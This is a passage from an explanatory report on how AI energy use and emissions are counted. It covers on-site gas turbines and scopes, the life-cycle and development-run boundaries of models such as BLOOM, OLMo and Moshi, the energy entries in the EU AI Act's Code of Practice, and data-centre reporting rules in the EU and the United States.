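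The 2015 rules remain in place until the final standard is published, which GHG Protocol (2026) plans for the last quarter of 2028. It is writing the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization and plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027. Trellis reported that the working group was due to reconvene in September 2026 to go through the comments.

Some organisations are acting sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets criteria for corporate climate targets, will require major electricity users to disclose how well their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright's *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (2026). Stauffer's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (2026) describes how Google is expanding its use of certificates that record the hour of generation.

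### Gas turbines at the data centre

Technology companies bought record amounts of clean energy in 2024 and 2025, but Fortune (2026) reports that they are also turning to natural gas to keep up with demand for AI. Some of that gas is burned at the data centres themselves. The AI company xAI, for example, installed gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, instead of waiting for a large enough grid connection.

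When a company generates electricity with its own turbines instead of buying it, the emissions move from Scope 2 to Scope 1. Suppose the example site switches from the average American grid, which emits 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, to turbines that emit 500. The first row of the table assumes that the owner buys certificates for all its grid electricity.

| Electricity supply | Scope 1 | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based |
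|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0 t | 77,500 t | 0 t |
| Own gas turbines | 105,000 t | 0 t | 0 t |

Actual emissions rise by about a third, while location-based Scope 2 emissions fall to zero. Anyone following only Scope 2 would conclude that the site had become clean. Under the market-based method, certificates for clean electricity reduce only Scope 2, so they can't lower the emissions reported for the turbines. A company that reported zero for this site before the switch would have to report 105,000 tonnes afterwards.

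If another firm owns and runs the turbines, however, and sells the electricity to the data centre, the emissions fall under that firm's Scope 1 and the data centre's Scope 2, where its owner may again be able to use certificates. Two sites with identical turbines could therefore report their emissions in different scopes.

On-site turbines also complicate emissions figures for a single prompt or training run. An analyst who multiplies the site's energy by the local grid's emission factor would use the wrong factor, and one who uses the company's Scope 2 average would miss the turbines. The formula that Elsworth and colleagues use for Gemini has a separate term for Scope 1, so it could include them. The Llama cards have only location-based and market-based columns, and neither obviously covers emissions from a turbine that the developer owns.

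## Manufacture, failed runs and the rest of the life cycle

Meta's Llama model cards include only the GPU-hours used to train the released models. Energy also goes into making the chips, testing designs, failed runs and, for many developers, generating training data with other models. After release, customers use the model, some fine-tune it, and the hardware is eventually scrapped. An energy or emissions figure therefore also has a boundary in time, and moving that boundary can multiply the figure several times over.

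### BLOOM: running, idling and manufacturing

The first study to draw a wide boundary around a large language model was about BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an international research project, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, which they first released in 2022, divide the emissions into three parts:

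- Running the chips: 24.7 tonnes. This is 1.08 million GPU-hours multiplied by the A100's rated power of 400 watts and the French grid's 57 grams per kilowatt-hour.
- Idle power: 14.6 tonnes, from the electricity that the network, storage, cooling and switched-on servers draw before any work begins.
- Manufacturing the servers and GPUs: 11.2 tonnes.

The total of 50.5 tonnes is about double the narrow figure. "Idle" here refers to the baseline part of the power that BLOOM's servers drew while they were busy, whereas Google's idle machines were waiting for prompts.

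The first two parts seem to overlap. Luccioni and colleagues measured the cluster drawing 27 kilowatts (kW) for network, storage and cooling with the servers off, another 64 kW with the servers on but idle, and another 109 kW during training, for a total of 200 kW. But their running figure is based on the chips' rated power, which works out at about 153 kW and already includes the chips' idle power. The idle part covers the 27 kW and the 64 kW, so adding it counts the chips' idle power twice. Multiplying the measured 200 kW by the 2,838 hours of training gives 568 megawatt-hours and 32 tonnes, compared with the study's 39. With manufacturing, the total would be about 44 tonnes, or 1.8 times the narrow figure.

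### Spreading manufacture over chip-hours

Embodied emissions come from making hardware and buildings. A chip serves many jobs over its life, so analysts give each job a share in proportion to the hours it used:

embodied emissions per chip-hour = manufacturing emissions / (lifetime in hours × share of hours in use).

Many studies call the last term utilisation, but it does not measure how close a chip gets to its peak speed. Both terms in the denominator are assumptions about the future, since nobody knows when an operator will retire a chip running today.

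Published studies differ widely in how long they assume hardware lasts and what share of that time it is in use. Luccioni and colleagues used six years and 85%, which the supercomputer's operator gave them. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which studied models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), divided the hardware's manufacturing impact by all the hours in four years. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) assumed four years and 60% for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026), which studied a French language model, spread the impact of the computing hardware over ten years, with about 88% of hours in use.

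The table applies each pair of assumptions to the same training run of a million GPU-hours on the same hardware, using Ai2's value of 463 kilograms per GPU, which includes the GPU's share of the server.

| Assumptions from | Lifetime | Share of hours in use | Embodied, per GPU-hour | Embodied, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie 7B | 10 years | 88% | 6.0 g | 6.0 t |
| BLOOM | 6 years | 85% | 10.4 g | 10.4 t |
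| Ai2 | 4 years | 100% | 13.2 g | 13.2 t |
| Moshi | 4 years | 60% | 22.0 g | 22.0 t |

The highest result is 3.7 times the lowest, although the factory emitted the same amount in every row. The ten-year figure also depends on who uses the chips later. Léobet and colleagues expect six years of heavy use followed by four of lighter use, so the later users bear 40% of the manufacturing emissions while doing less of the computation.

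The 463-kilogram figure is weakly supported. Ai2 took it from the BLOOM study, which combined an estimate of 150 kilograms per GPU with data for a similar server without GPUs. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the 150 kilograms to a source that called it an "arbitrary carbon footprint value". Using Google's manufacturing data for five generations of its TPUs, the paper estimates 208 to 585 kilograms per chip, including transport. For the H100, Léobet and colleagues use 164 kilograms, based on a footprint published by NVIDIA that has only partial coverage.

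Estimates of embodied emissions also depend on which equipment they include. Computing hardware accounts for only about a third of the emissions from equipping the part of Jean Zay that trained Lucie. Storage, cooling and power equipment make up the rest, and the BLOOM and Ai2 figures leave out most of this equipment.

### Cleaner electricity, larger share

Switching a data centre to cleaner electricity cuts the emissions from running a chip but not the embodied emissions from making it, so the embodied share of the total grows. Schneider and colleagues calculated lifetime emissions for the TPU v6e, a chip Google introduced in 2024, using several methods of accounting for electricity. Their figures are per chip over six years, and the embodied emissions include a share of those from the host and the building.

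| Electricity accounting | Use | Embodied | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 5,759 kg | 692 kg | 11% |
| Hourly matching, 2023 supply | 3,305 kg | 692 kg | 17% |
| Market-based | 2,141 kg | 692 kg | 24% |
| Hourly matching, 90% clean (hypothetical) | 509 kg | 692 kg | 58% |

The chip uses the same amount of electricity in every row. The first three rows also cover the same year's supply, so the embodied share rises from 11% to 24% because the accounting method changes, not because the factory is dirtier.

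Lucie shows the same effect on a real grid. French electricity emitted 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Léobet and colleagues attribute 46% of the cluster's annual emissions to manufacturing, including small amounts from leaking refrigerant and diesel. At the American average of 369 grams, the share would be about 5%.

The trend would weaken if the factories also switched to clean electricity. Schneider and colleagues estimate that supplying both the data centres and the factories with 90% clean electricity would make the split roughly even.

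Under the GHG Protocol's corporate rules, a company counts all the emissions from manufacturing a chip in the year it buys the chip, rather than spreading them over the chip's useful life. Buying 1,000 of these chips would therefore add 692 tonnes to the company's accounts in the first year and nothing in the next five, whereas a life-cycle study would assign about 115 tonnes to each of the six years. As a result, manufacture makes up a larger share of emissions in a fast-growing company's annual report than in a life-cycle study of a single chip.

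### Experiments and failed runs

Ai2's 2025 study of its OLMo models (Morrison et al.), which have up to 13 billion active parameters, included the 813 development runs that came before the final training runs. In these, researchers tested settings, data mixtures and small versions of the models. The development runs accounted for 159 tonnes of carbon emissions, the final runs for 312 and hardware manufacture for 22, a total of 493 tonnes. The electricity figures are a lower bound, because the researchers measured only GPU power and added the data centre's overhead but not the power used by the rest of the server.

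Even with full records, deciding which runs are "final" takes judgement. Six of the models counted as final, with about 29 tonnes between them, were never released and were used for internal experiments. Classing them as development instead would raise the development total to about 188 tonnes.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, repeated the exercise for Olmo 3, a newer family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 6.85 million GPU-hours and the final runs 1.49 million. Development therefore made up 82% of all GPU-hours, double its share of about 41% in the earlier study. They compare the 82% with "~50%" in the earlier study, but that figure is development relative to final training.

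The new study also reports total emissions of 4,251 tonnes, roughly eight times higher than in the earlier study, and attributes the increase to larger models and a more complex process. Part of the increase comes from a wider system boundary, because the new study multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other IT equipment, which the earlier study left out. Without that factor, emissions would have grown about fivefold.

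The Moshi study traces a model's development furthest back, because Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues the logs of 3,534 training runs and total figures for the underlying language model. The final runs used less than 4% of about three million GPU-hours. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, and debugging took 4%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a design to see whether it matters). Failed runs were 42% of the logged runs but only 10% of the computation, since the researchers usually stopped them early.

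| Project | Final runs' share of GPU-hours | Total relative to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2025 study | 59% | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 31% | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3, without synthetic data | 18% | 5.6 |
| Moshi | under 4% | over 25 |

These ratios do not show which projects were most wasteful. BigScience released several of the smaller models it trained on the way to BLOOM, so other people could use some of the work counted as overhead in the table. Moshi was a new kind of model from a new laboratory with no earlier projects to build on. For the laboratory's more conventional language model, final training took 15% of the computation, close to the Olmo 3 figure. Olmo 3 also had more stages to tune than the earlier OLMo models. Development took more than 90% of the GPU-hours in every stage after pre-training, compared with 68.5% in pre-training.

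Large companies probably have similar ratios, though the evidence is indirect. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs made up only 10 to 23% of research computing costs at three major AI companies. These percentages are shares of company-wide spending, which includes research that never led to a model.

### What DeepSeek left out

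DeepSeek (2024) reports that the "full training" of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The company states that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, so it is not the full cost of developing the model.

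The excluded energy use could be large. If DeepSeek's servers drew as much power as H100 servers in heavy training, the official run used about 2.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh), excluding cooling. Applying Olmo 3's ratio of 5.6 gives about 15 GWh for the whole programme. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the real ratio, but both figures could be correct because the second covers more of the work.

The table of costs lists only 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, the refinement after the main run. At this stage, DeepSeek used a technique called distillation to transfer reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1 models, but the table has no entry for training that R1 model. This kind of omission is harder to notice than missing experiments, because some of V3's ability comes directly from computation done for another model.

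### Adding the customers

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers use as well as training. The company commissioned a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2 from the consultancy Carbone 4, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The total was 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, including hardware manufacture and electricity emissions calculated by the location-based method. A 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, accounts for 1.14 grams.

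Mistral calls the 20,400 tonnes the footprint of "training", but gives the figure as of January 2025, "after 18 months of usage". The written announcement does not divide the total between training and usage, so it can't be compared with BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes or any other training figure. The 18 months are also puzzling, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before January 2025. At 1.14 grams each, about 18 billion replies would account for the entire total.

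Mistral's figure per reply is about 12 times Google's location-based figure of 0.093 grams for a median Gemini prompt. Both figures include manufacture. The accounting method for electricity can't explain this gap, so most of it probably comes from differences in the models, the length of the replies, the hardware and the local grids. Mistral warns that its estimate for GPU manufacture is approximate and makes up a significant part of the total.

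How soon using a model causes more emissions than training it depends heavily on how busy the machines are. The 2025 Ai2 study simulated a chat service on one H100. OLMo 2 7B would have to answer 20.9 billion requests to match the emissions from its final training run if all the requests arrived at once, but only 1.05 billion if they arrived one per second, because each request then used about 20 times as much energy.

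The grid also affects how training compares with use. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM as a small online service for 18 days. At that rate, the service would have taken about 23 years to use as much electricity as the training run, but less than four years to match its emissions, because the service ran in an American region with seven times the carbon intensity of the French grid used for training.

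### Training that consists of inference

These accounts assume that training and use are separate activities, which is less and less true. Olmo 3's reasoning models learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. The written attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy of the final post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting for these attempts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* calls generating them functionally identical to answering users on a large scale.

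Ai2 also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic training data and filter problems, again by running finished models. That added 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 from all the final training runs. A developer could reasonably count this work as use of the old model or as development of the new one. Including it in both categories would count it twice, and because no common rule exists, a laboratory could also leave it out of both.

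Research by AI agents makes the problem worse. When an agent proposes a training recipe, runs an experiment and reads the result, the experiment is development, but running the agent is inference on an existing model. If a company counts that inference energy with its customers' requests, it understates the energy used to develop the new model and overstates the energy used to serve customers with the old one. Laws that count training compute also have to specify whether the agent's inference is included.

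### The case for each boundary

The narrow account is easier to audit because a final run has a start, an end and a log. An auditor can compare its GPU-hours with the developer's scheduling records or a cloud company's invoices. The narrow account also allows comparisons between developers. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, applied the same formula and the average carbon intensity of the American grid to those models, BLOOM and OPT. This ignored BLOOM's use of low-carbon French electricity, but it showed differences in the training itself.

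Wider accounts are harder to compare, because research has no natural starting point. DeepSeek tested V3's architecture in V2, for example, so the energy used for that work could be assigned to either model or to both. A new laboratory like Kyutai would report a higher total than an older one that did its exploratory work years earlier. Wider accounts also require more trust in the developer, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a list of failed runs is complete.

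But a developer can shrink the narrow figure without using less energy. It can run more experiments to find a recipe that needs less computation in the final run, or have another model generate the data. Both may be good engineering, but they move computation outside the boundary. A figure that leaves out four fifths of the GPU-hours is wrong as a measure of what it took to produce a model, however well an auditor has checked the rest.

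*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* proposes that developers publish at least a multiplier for development beside the figure for the final run. For Olmo 3, they would report 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final runs and a multiplier of 5.6 for the whole project, with synthetic data listed separately. This seems the best compromise available, because a reader who distrusts the multiplier can still use the figure for the final runs.

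## What AI developers must report about their models

Ai2 and Kyutai chose to open their development records, but few developers do. According to Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, 84% of 754 models deployed between 2010 and early 2025 came with no environmental information. Another 14% came with indirect information, such as the model's size, and only 2%, or about 15 models, came with direct figures for energy or emissions. This count weights every model equally, however many people use it. It also predates the main legal duty to document energy use. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption, but it lets them decide what that includes.

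### Annex XI and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that does not know the consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The Annex does not mention chips, servers, cooling, idle machines or failed runs.

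Free and open-source models that meet the Act's conditions are exempt unless they have systemic risk. Ai2's OLMo models, which have some of the most detailed public accounts of energy use, would probably need no documentation.

European standards could eventually define the detailed documentation requirements, which are still unspecified. The Commission has requested standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but the standards bodies have not delivered them, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

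For now, the most specific instructions are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help demonstrate that they comply with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted it as adequate on 1 August 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records. The Code's transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, includes a Model Documentation Form with these entries on energy and computation:

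| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours (MWh), measured or estimated, to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" |
| Method for training energy | A free description, with 100 words recommended |
| Computation used for inference | FLOP for a benchmark task, to at least two significant figures |
| Method for inference | The task and the hardware, both chosen by the developer |
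| Training time | Days by the clock and chip-days for each type of chip |
| Computation used for training | FLOP, to at least two significant figures |

Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most 5%, so the form's precision requirement is fairly strict. But developers can describe their method in their own words, which lets them choose almost any system boundary.

### One model, two completed forms

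Suppose a company trains a model on H100s. The final run takes 5 million GPU-hours, and experiments and failed runs take another 10 million. The servers draw 970 watts per GPU, as in the heavy training measured at Brookhaven, and the building has a PUE of 1.15. The company could complete the energy entries in either of these ways:

| | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | 3.5 × 10^3 MWh | 1.7 × 10^4 MWh |
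| Method | GPU-hours of the final training run multiplied by the manufacturer's rated power of 700 watts | Metered server energy for all training runs, including experiments and failed runs, multiplied by the site's PUE |

The wide figure is 4.8 times the narrow one, although the company used the same electricity in both cases. Counting the earlier runs multiplies the figure by 3, counting the whole server at its measured draw by 1.39, and counting the building by 1.15.

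Both the narrow and the wide version appear to comply. The narrow one fits the form's phrase "energy used for training", which a reader could easily take to mean the run that produced the model. The wide one has some support in Annex XI, which places energy among the details of how the provider developed the model. The Commission's guidelines on counting training compute list which computation to include, but the form does not apply that list to energy. A developer could therefore enter compute and energy figures with different boundaries on the same form.

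If the developer described the boundary fully, an official who read both descriptions would notice the difference and could roughly convert one figure into the other using the chip-days from the same form. "Estimated from hardware usage and power data" would accurately describe either version, but the official would learn almost nothing from it.

The estimates are also likely to be rough. *Measuring What Matters*, a review by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, found widespread reliance on indirect estimates of training energy. The form accepts both estimates and measurements but has no separate box to show which the developer used.

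### Inference in FLOP

Oliver and Bommasani accept that a model's energy consumption under Annex XI includes inference as well as training. For inference, however, their form requires developers to report only computation. They explain that inference energy depends on more than the model, so they limited the entry to a quantity that depends on the model alone.

Two benchmarks' energy figures for Llama 3.1 70B differ 40-fold, and a developer that releases a model for others to run can't know how busy those users' servers will be. The amount of computation, however, would be about the same in both benchmarks. Generating one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so 100,000 tokens from Llama 3.1 70B would take about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP.

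The FLOP entry leaves out most of what determines a model's energy use, and the developer's choice of task can make it misleading. The form suggests generating 100,000 tokens as a possible task. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, so R1 would need about an eleventh of the computation for this task. Yet R1 used far more GPU energy per answer in the ML.ENERGY results, partly because its answers were much longer. An official who had only the FLOP entries would probably misjudge which model used more energy to answer a question.

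The argument for reporting computation instead of energy is also weaker for companies that run their own models. Google measured the energy of Gemini prompts across its fleet, so it knows more than the number of operations. The Act allows a provider to rely on computing resources when the energy is unknown, but the Code allows even a provider with meter readings to report only FLOP.

### The dispute over "N/A"

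Developers who rent their hardware have a practical objection to energy reporting. The cloud company owns the meters and may not share the readings, so the developer might know only how many GPU-hours it paid for. If a developer can't estimate training energy because a compute or hardware supplier has not provided critical information, the Code allows it to enter "N/A" and state what kind of information is missing.

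Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the AI Act through the legislative process, called this exemption a loophole. On 29 July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to fix it when assessing the Code. The Commission accepted the Code three days later. By the end of October, he had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, 2025).

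Lagodinsky seems to be right about the text of the Act. If a provider doesn't know its energy consumption, the Act provides for an estimate based on computing resources. It doesn't allow the provider to leave the figure out.

An estimate is nearly always possible, too. The form's own example of an entry for training time is 4 × 10^5 days on A100s and 2 × 10^5 days on H100s. At rated powers of 400 and 700 watts, these come to

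(400,000 × 24 × 0.4 kW) + (200,000 × 24 × 0.7 kW) = 7.2 million kilowatt-hours, or 7,200 MWh.

The H100 measurements in *From the chip to the server* suggest that such an estimate might be about 28% too low or 22% too high for server energy, before adding the building's overhead. Even with that error, it is much more useful than no figure. Tenants can often also read the power sensors on the GPUs they rent, and large cloud companies publish PUE values. The exemption would make more sense for an unusual chip whose manufacturer publishes no power rating.

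The same calculation weakens the claim that the duty is unenforceable, because the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, can request the chip-days and make its own estimate. As Oliver and Bommasani state, signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a developer that writes "N/A" may satisfy the Code and still breach the Act.

When Lagodinsky first raised the problem, he asked the Commission to amend the Code. He also suggested approving it through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. Unless the Code was amended first, approving it would extend the exemption across the EU too. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

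The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy, explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and set out how it would decide on an implementing act (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman has no power to rewrite the Code, so any change is up to the Commission.

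The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act while the inquiry was open. Their *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, was intended to simplify how the rules are implemented. The energy duty appears to remain, since three months later Anjinho was still urging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives for energy data.

### Who sees the form

A completed form normally stays with the developer. The AI Office can request particular entries for itself or on behalf of national authorities, but it must state a legal basis and a purpose, and the entries must be strictly necessary for its task. Officials must then keep them confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form directly from the developer, but not the energy entries. A business choosing between two models therefore can't use the form to compare their energy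 consumption. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

National authorities receive less detail than the AI Office. They see training energy to two significant figures, but training compute only to the nearest power of ten and training time only as a range, such as one to three months. They therefore lack the chip-days needed for the simplest check of the energy figure.

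The main argument for this confidentiality is that it protects trade secrets. A rival that knew how much energy was used to train a model could estimate how much computation the training took and what it cost. If the rival also knew the amount of computation from another source, it could work out how efficiently the developer used its chips. The energy used for inference could give clues to the model's size or the profit margin on each answer.

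Confidentiality is a much better argument against publishing energy figures than against reporting them to a regulator. The AI Office can already obtain the training compute and the exact number of parameters, which are at least as sensitive, so an energy figure adds little risk. Even for publication, the experience so far is mixed. Meta and DeepSeek have published GPU-hours, from which anyone can estimate training energy. Google has published the energy used by a median prompt, but not the mean or the number of prompts, which would have revealed far more about its business.

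Publishing energy use as a range is a possible compromise. The form already uses ranges for model size. The AI Office receives the exact number of parameters, while national authorities receive a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. A public energy range could work the same way, but it would need a fixed system boundary, because the two figures for the invented model could easily fall into different ranges.

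### The power to fix a method

Article 53(5) allows the Commission to specify how providers measure and calculate energy and compute, so that their documentation is comparable and verifiable. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a binding rule that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Code lets providers describe their methods in their own words, but explicitly only until such an act exists.

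In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation for a study of how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) gives the closing date as 15 May. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the Commission wanted answers from developers, companies that deploy AI, and their suppliers of components and services. Including suppliers was sensible because they hold the readings that tenants say they lack.

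The questions covered access to data on training and inference, and which indicators of AI performance would be suitable. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the Commission considers data on computation, electricity and hardware necessary for a full picture. These data go beyond what the Code requires, which includes no electricity data for inference. The AI Office promised a summary of the responses, but neither the summary nor a delegated act appears to have followed by early December 2026.

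The study may also lead to a label for energy and emissions. An energy label would need a standard task, since the energy per answer depends heavily on its length. An emissions label would also need a standard carbon intensity for electricity. The same model on the same servers would cause about 17 times as many emissions on the average American grid as on the French one. A label based on each developer's actual electricity would mostly reward developers for where their data centres are, or for their clean-energy contracts if the Commission allowed market-based accounting.

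### Where proposed standards draw the boundary

The Commission could build on existing methods. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (May 2026) lists more than a dozen standards, tools and company studies, which differ mainly in how much equipment they count and whether they include training.

AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face runs with Salesforce, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, has the narrowest boundary because it counts only the energy GPUs use during inference. Outsiders can repeat the test on any open model without the developer's help, which would make it suitable for a label. But a label based on it would omit the energy used by training and idle machines.

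*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder, Herbrich and Hacker, 2024) recommends measuring energy at the level of all the servers used, and interprets the AI Act as covering inference. The recommended boundary includes the host machine but not the building. This seems a good choice for a report about a model, because a developer has some control over how its software uses a server but often none over a landlord's chillers.

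Google's method for Gemini prompts also counts the energy used by idle machines and the data center building. But it covers only inference, and a developer could apply it only with records from every machine that runs its models. Google has those records because it owns the machines. A start-up that rents capacity from three cloud companies would need all three to share theirs.

The Green Software Foundation, an industry association, has a specification that measures emissions rather than energy. Its Software Carbon Intensity for AI extends a general standard for software, which uses the formula

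score = (E × I + M) / R,

where E is the energy used, I is the emissions per unit of electricity, M is the share of emissions from manufacturing the hardware, and R is the functional unit, such as one answer. The AI version covers both training and inference, and counts processors, accelerators, memory and storage.

Combining training and inference in one score requires an assumption about future use. The 11,390 tonnes of emissions from training the Llama 3.1 models would add 1.1 grams to each answer if spread over ten billion answers, but only 0.01 grams if spread over a trillion. The developer has to choose a number before knowing how much the model will be used, so it would be safer to report training separately.

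Several standards bodies want still wider reporting. IEEE, an engineering association, is developing a standard, P7100, that covers energy, water, emissions, materials and computing efficiency in both training and inference. It includes methods for separating AI work from other work on shared machines, which would help developers who rent their machines. The International Telecommunication Union and the European standards body ETSI have a joint method for assessing the full life cycle, including raw materials, and the French standards body AFNOR has another. Unlike an energy figure, these methods could show, for example, whether replacing old chips early is worth the emissions from making new ones. But they would require manufacturing data that chip companies have mostly not published.

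ISO/IEC TR 20226 surveys the environmental aspects of AI and possible ways to measure them as background for later standards, so a developer couldn't use it by itself to complete the energy entry.

| Proposal | What it counts | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | GPUs | Inference | Energy per task, stars |
| Ebert and colleagues | All servers used | Training and inference | Energy |
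| Google's method | Servers, idle machines, building | Inference | Energy, emissions and water per prompt |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI | Computing hardware and its manufacture | Training and inference | Emissions per functional unit |
| IEEE P7100 | Energy, water, emissions and materials | Training and inference | Separate figures for each |
| ITU and ETSI method | Full life cycle, including raw materials | Training and inference | Several environmental impacts |

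Specifying which equipment to count would remove only part of the difference between the two completed forms. If the delegated act adopted the server boundary of Ebert and colleagues, the invented company could still report 4,850 MWh for its final run or 14,550 MWh for all its runs. Its highest possible answer would be 3 times its lowest, down from 4.8 times, and the remaining gap would come entirely from which runs it counted.

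The Commission could deal with both problems by requiring three entries: server energy for the final run, server energy for the other runs, and PUE. The company would write 4,850 MWh, 9,700 MWh and 1.15, and an official could calculate any of the totals above except the one based on rated power. Energy used to generate synthetic training data would need its own entry, since developers could classify it either way. A developer that rents its machines could enter an estimate for each item if it marked the figure as an estimate and gave the chip-hours behind it.

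## What data centres must report

Data centre operators have electricity meters that many AI developers lack. It is also hard for an operator to shrink its annual total by redefining the boundary, because everything behind the site's main meter counts, including idle servers, cooling and electrical losses. But the total doesn't show what the electricity was used for. Servers in one building may train one AI model, answer questions with two others and run a bank's payroll. Lenoir, Valdivia and colleagues note in *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* that only a small subset of data centres work exclusively on AI.

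### Who reports, and above what size

The EU already requires data centres to report, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (European Commission, 2024). The United States has only proposals. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, published plans for a national survey, described in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026). In Congress, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán want large AI data centres to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Senate version of their bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Eugene Vindman has proposed a separate Data Center Oversight Act, described in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026).

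| | EU database | EIA survey | AI Environmental Impacts Act | Data Center Oversight Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Data centre operators | About 1,400 respondents | Operators of AI data centres | Data centre operators |
| Minimum size | 500 kW | 1 MW | Above 50 MW | No figure in Edwards's article |
| Measure of size | Nominal power of the installed IT equipment | IT design capacity | "Maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load" | No measure in Edwards's article |
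| Content | Energy, water, waste heat, renewable energy | Energy use, physical and operational characteristics | Energy, water, pollution, noise, electronic waste | Ownership, energy, water, costs that utility customers might bear |
| Who sees it | Commission and national governments; the public sees only aggregates | EIA; the public sees only aggregates | EPA and the public, except for confidential business information | EIA and the public |
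| Status, early December 2026 | In force | Open for comment until 26 January 2027 | Introduced in June 2026 | Introduced in October 2026 |

The highest threshold is 100 times the lowest. A university's server room could fall under the European rules, while the Beyer-Barragán bill would cover only very large sites.

### The European database

A European operator determines whether it must report by adding up the nominal power demand of all the servers, storage and network equipment in its computer rooms. If it can't determine this, it may use the largest IT load that the building's power and cooling systems can support, and it must state which measure it chose. A hall built for 2 MW that so far holds 300 kW of servers is below the 500 kW reporting threshold by the first measure but at four times the threshold by the second.

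Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They measure total energy where it enters the site and include fuel used for cooling, with a separate figure for backup generators. They measure IT energy at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), as for a category 1 PUE.

Each data centre on a campus needs its own report. But the regulation allows a data centre to be a "group of structures", so five buildings on one site could reasonably appear as one entry or five.

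The first rounds of reporting had large gaps, some of which the rules permitted. In the first round, due in September 2024, operators could leave out both total energy and IT energy if they had technical reasons and explained them. Calculating a PUE requires both figures. For the first two rounds, landlords who couldn't gather certain data from their tenants could instead estimate how much of the floor area their report covered.

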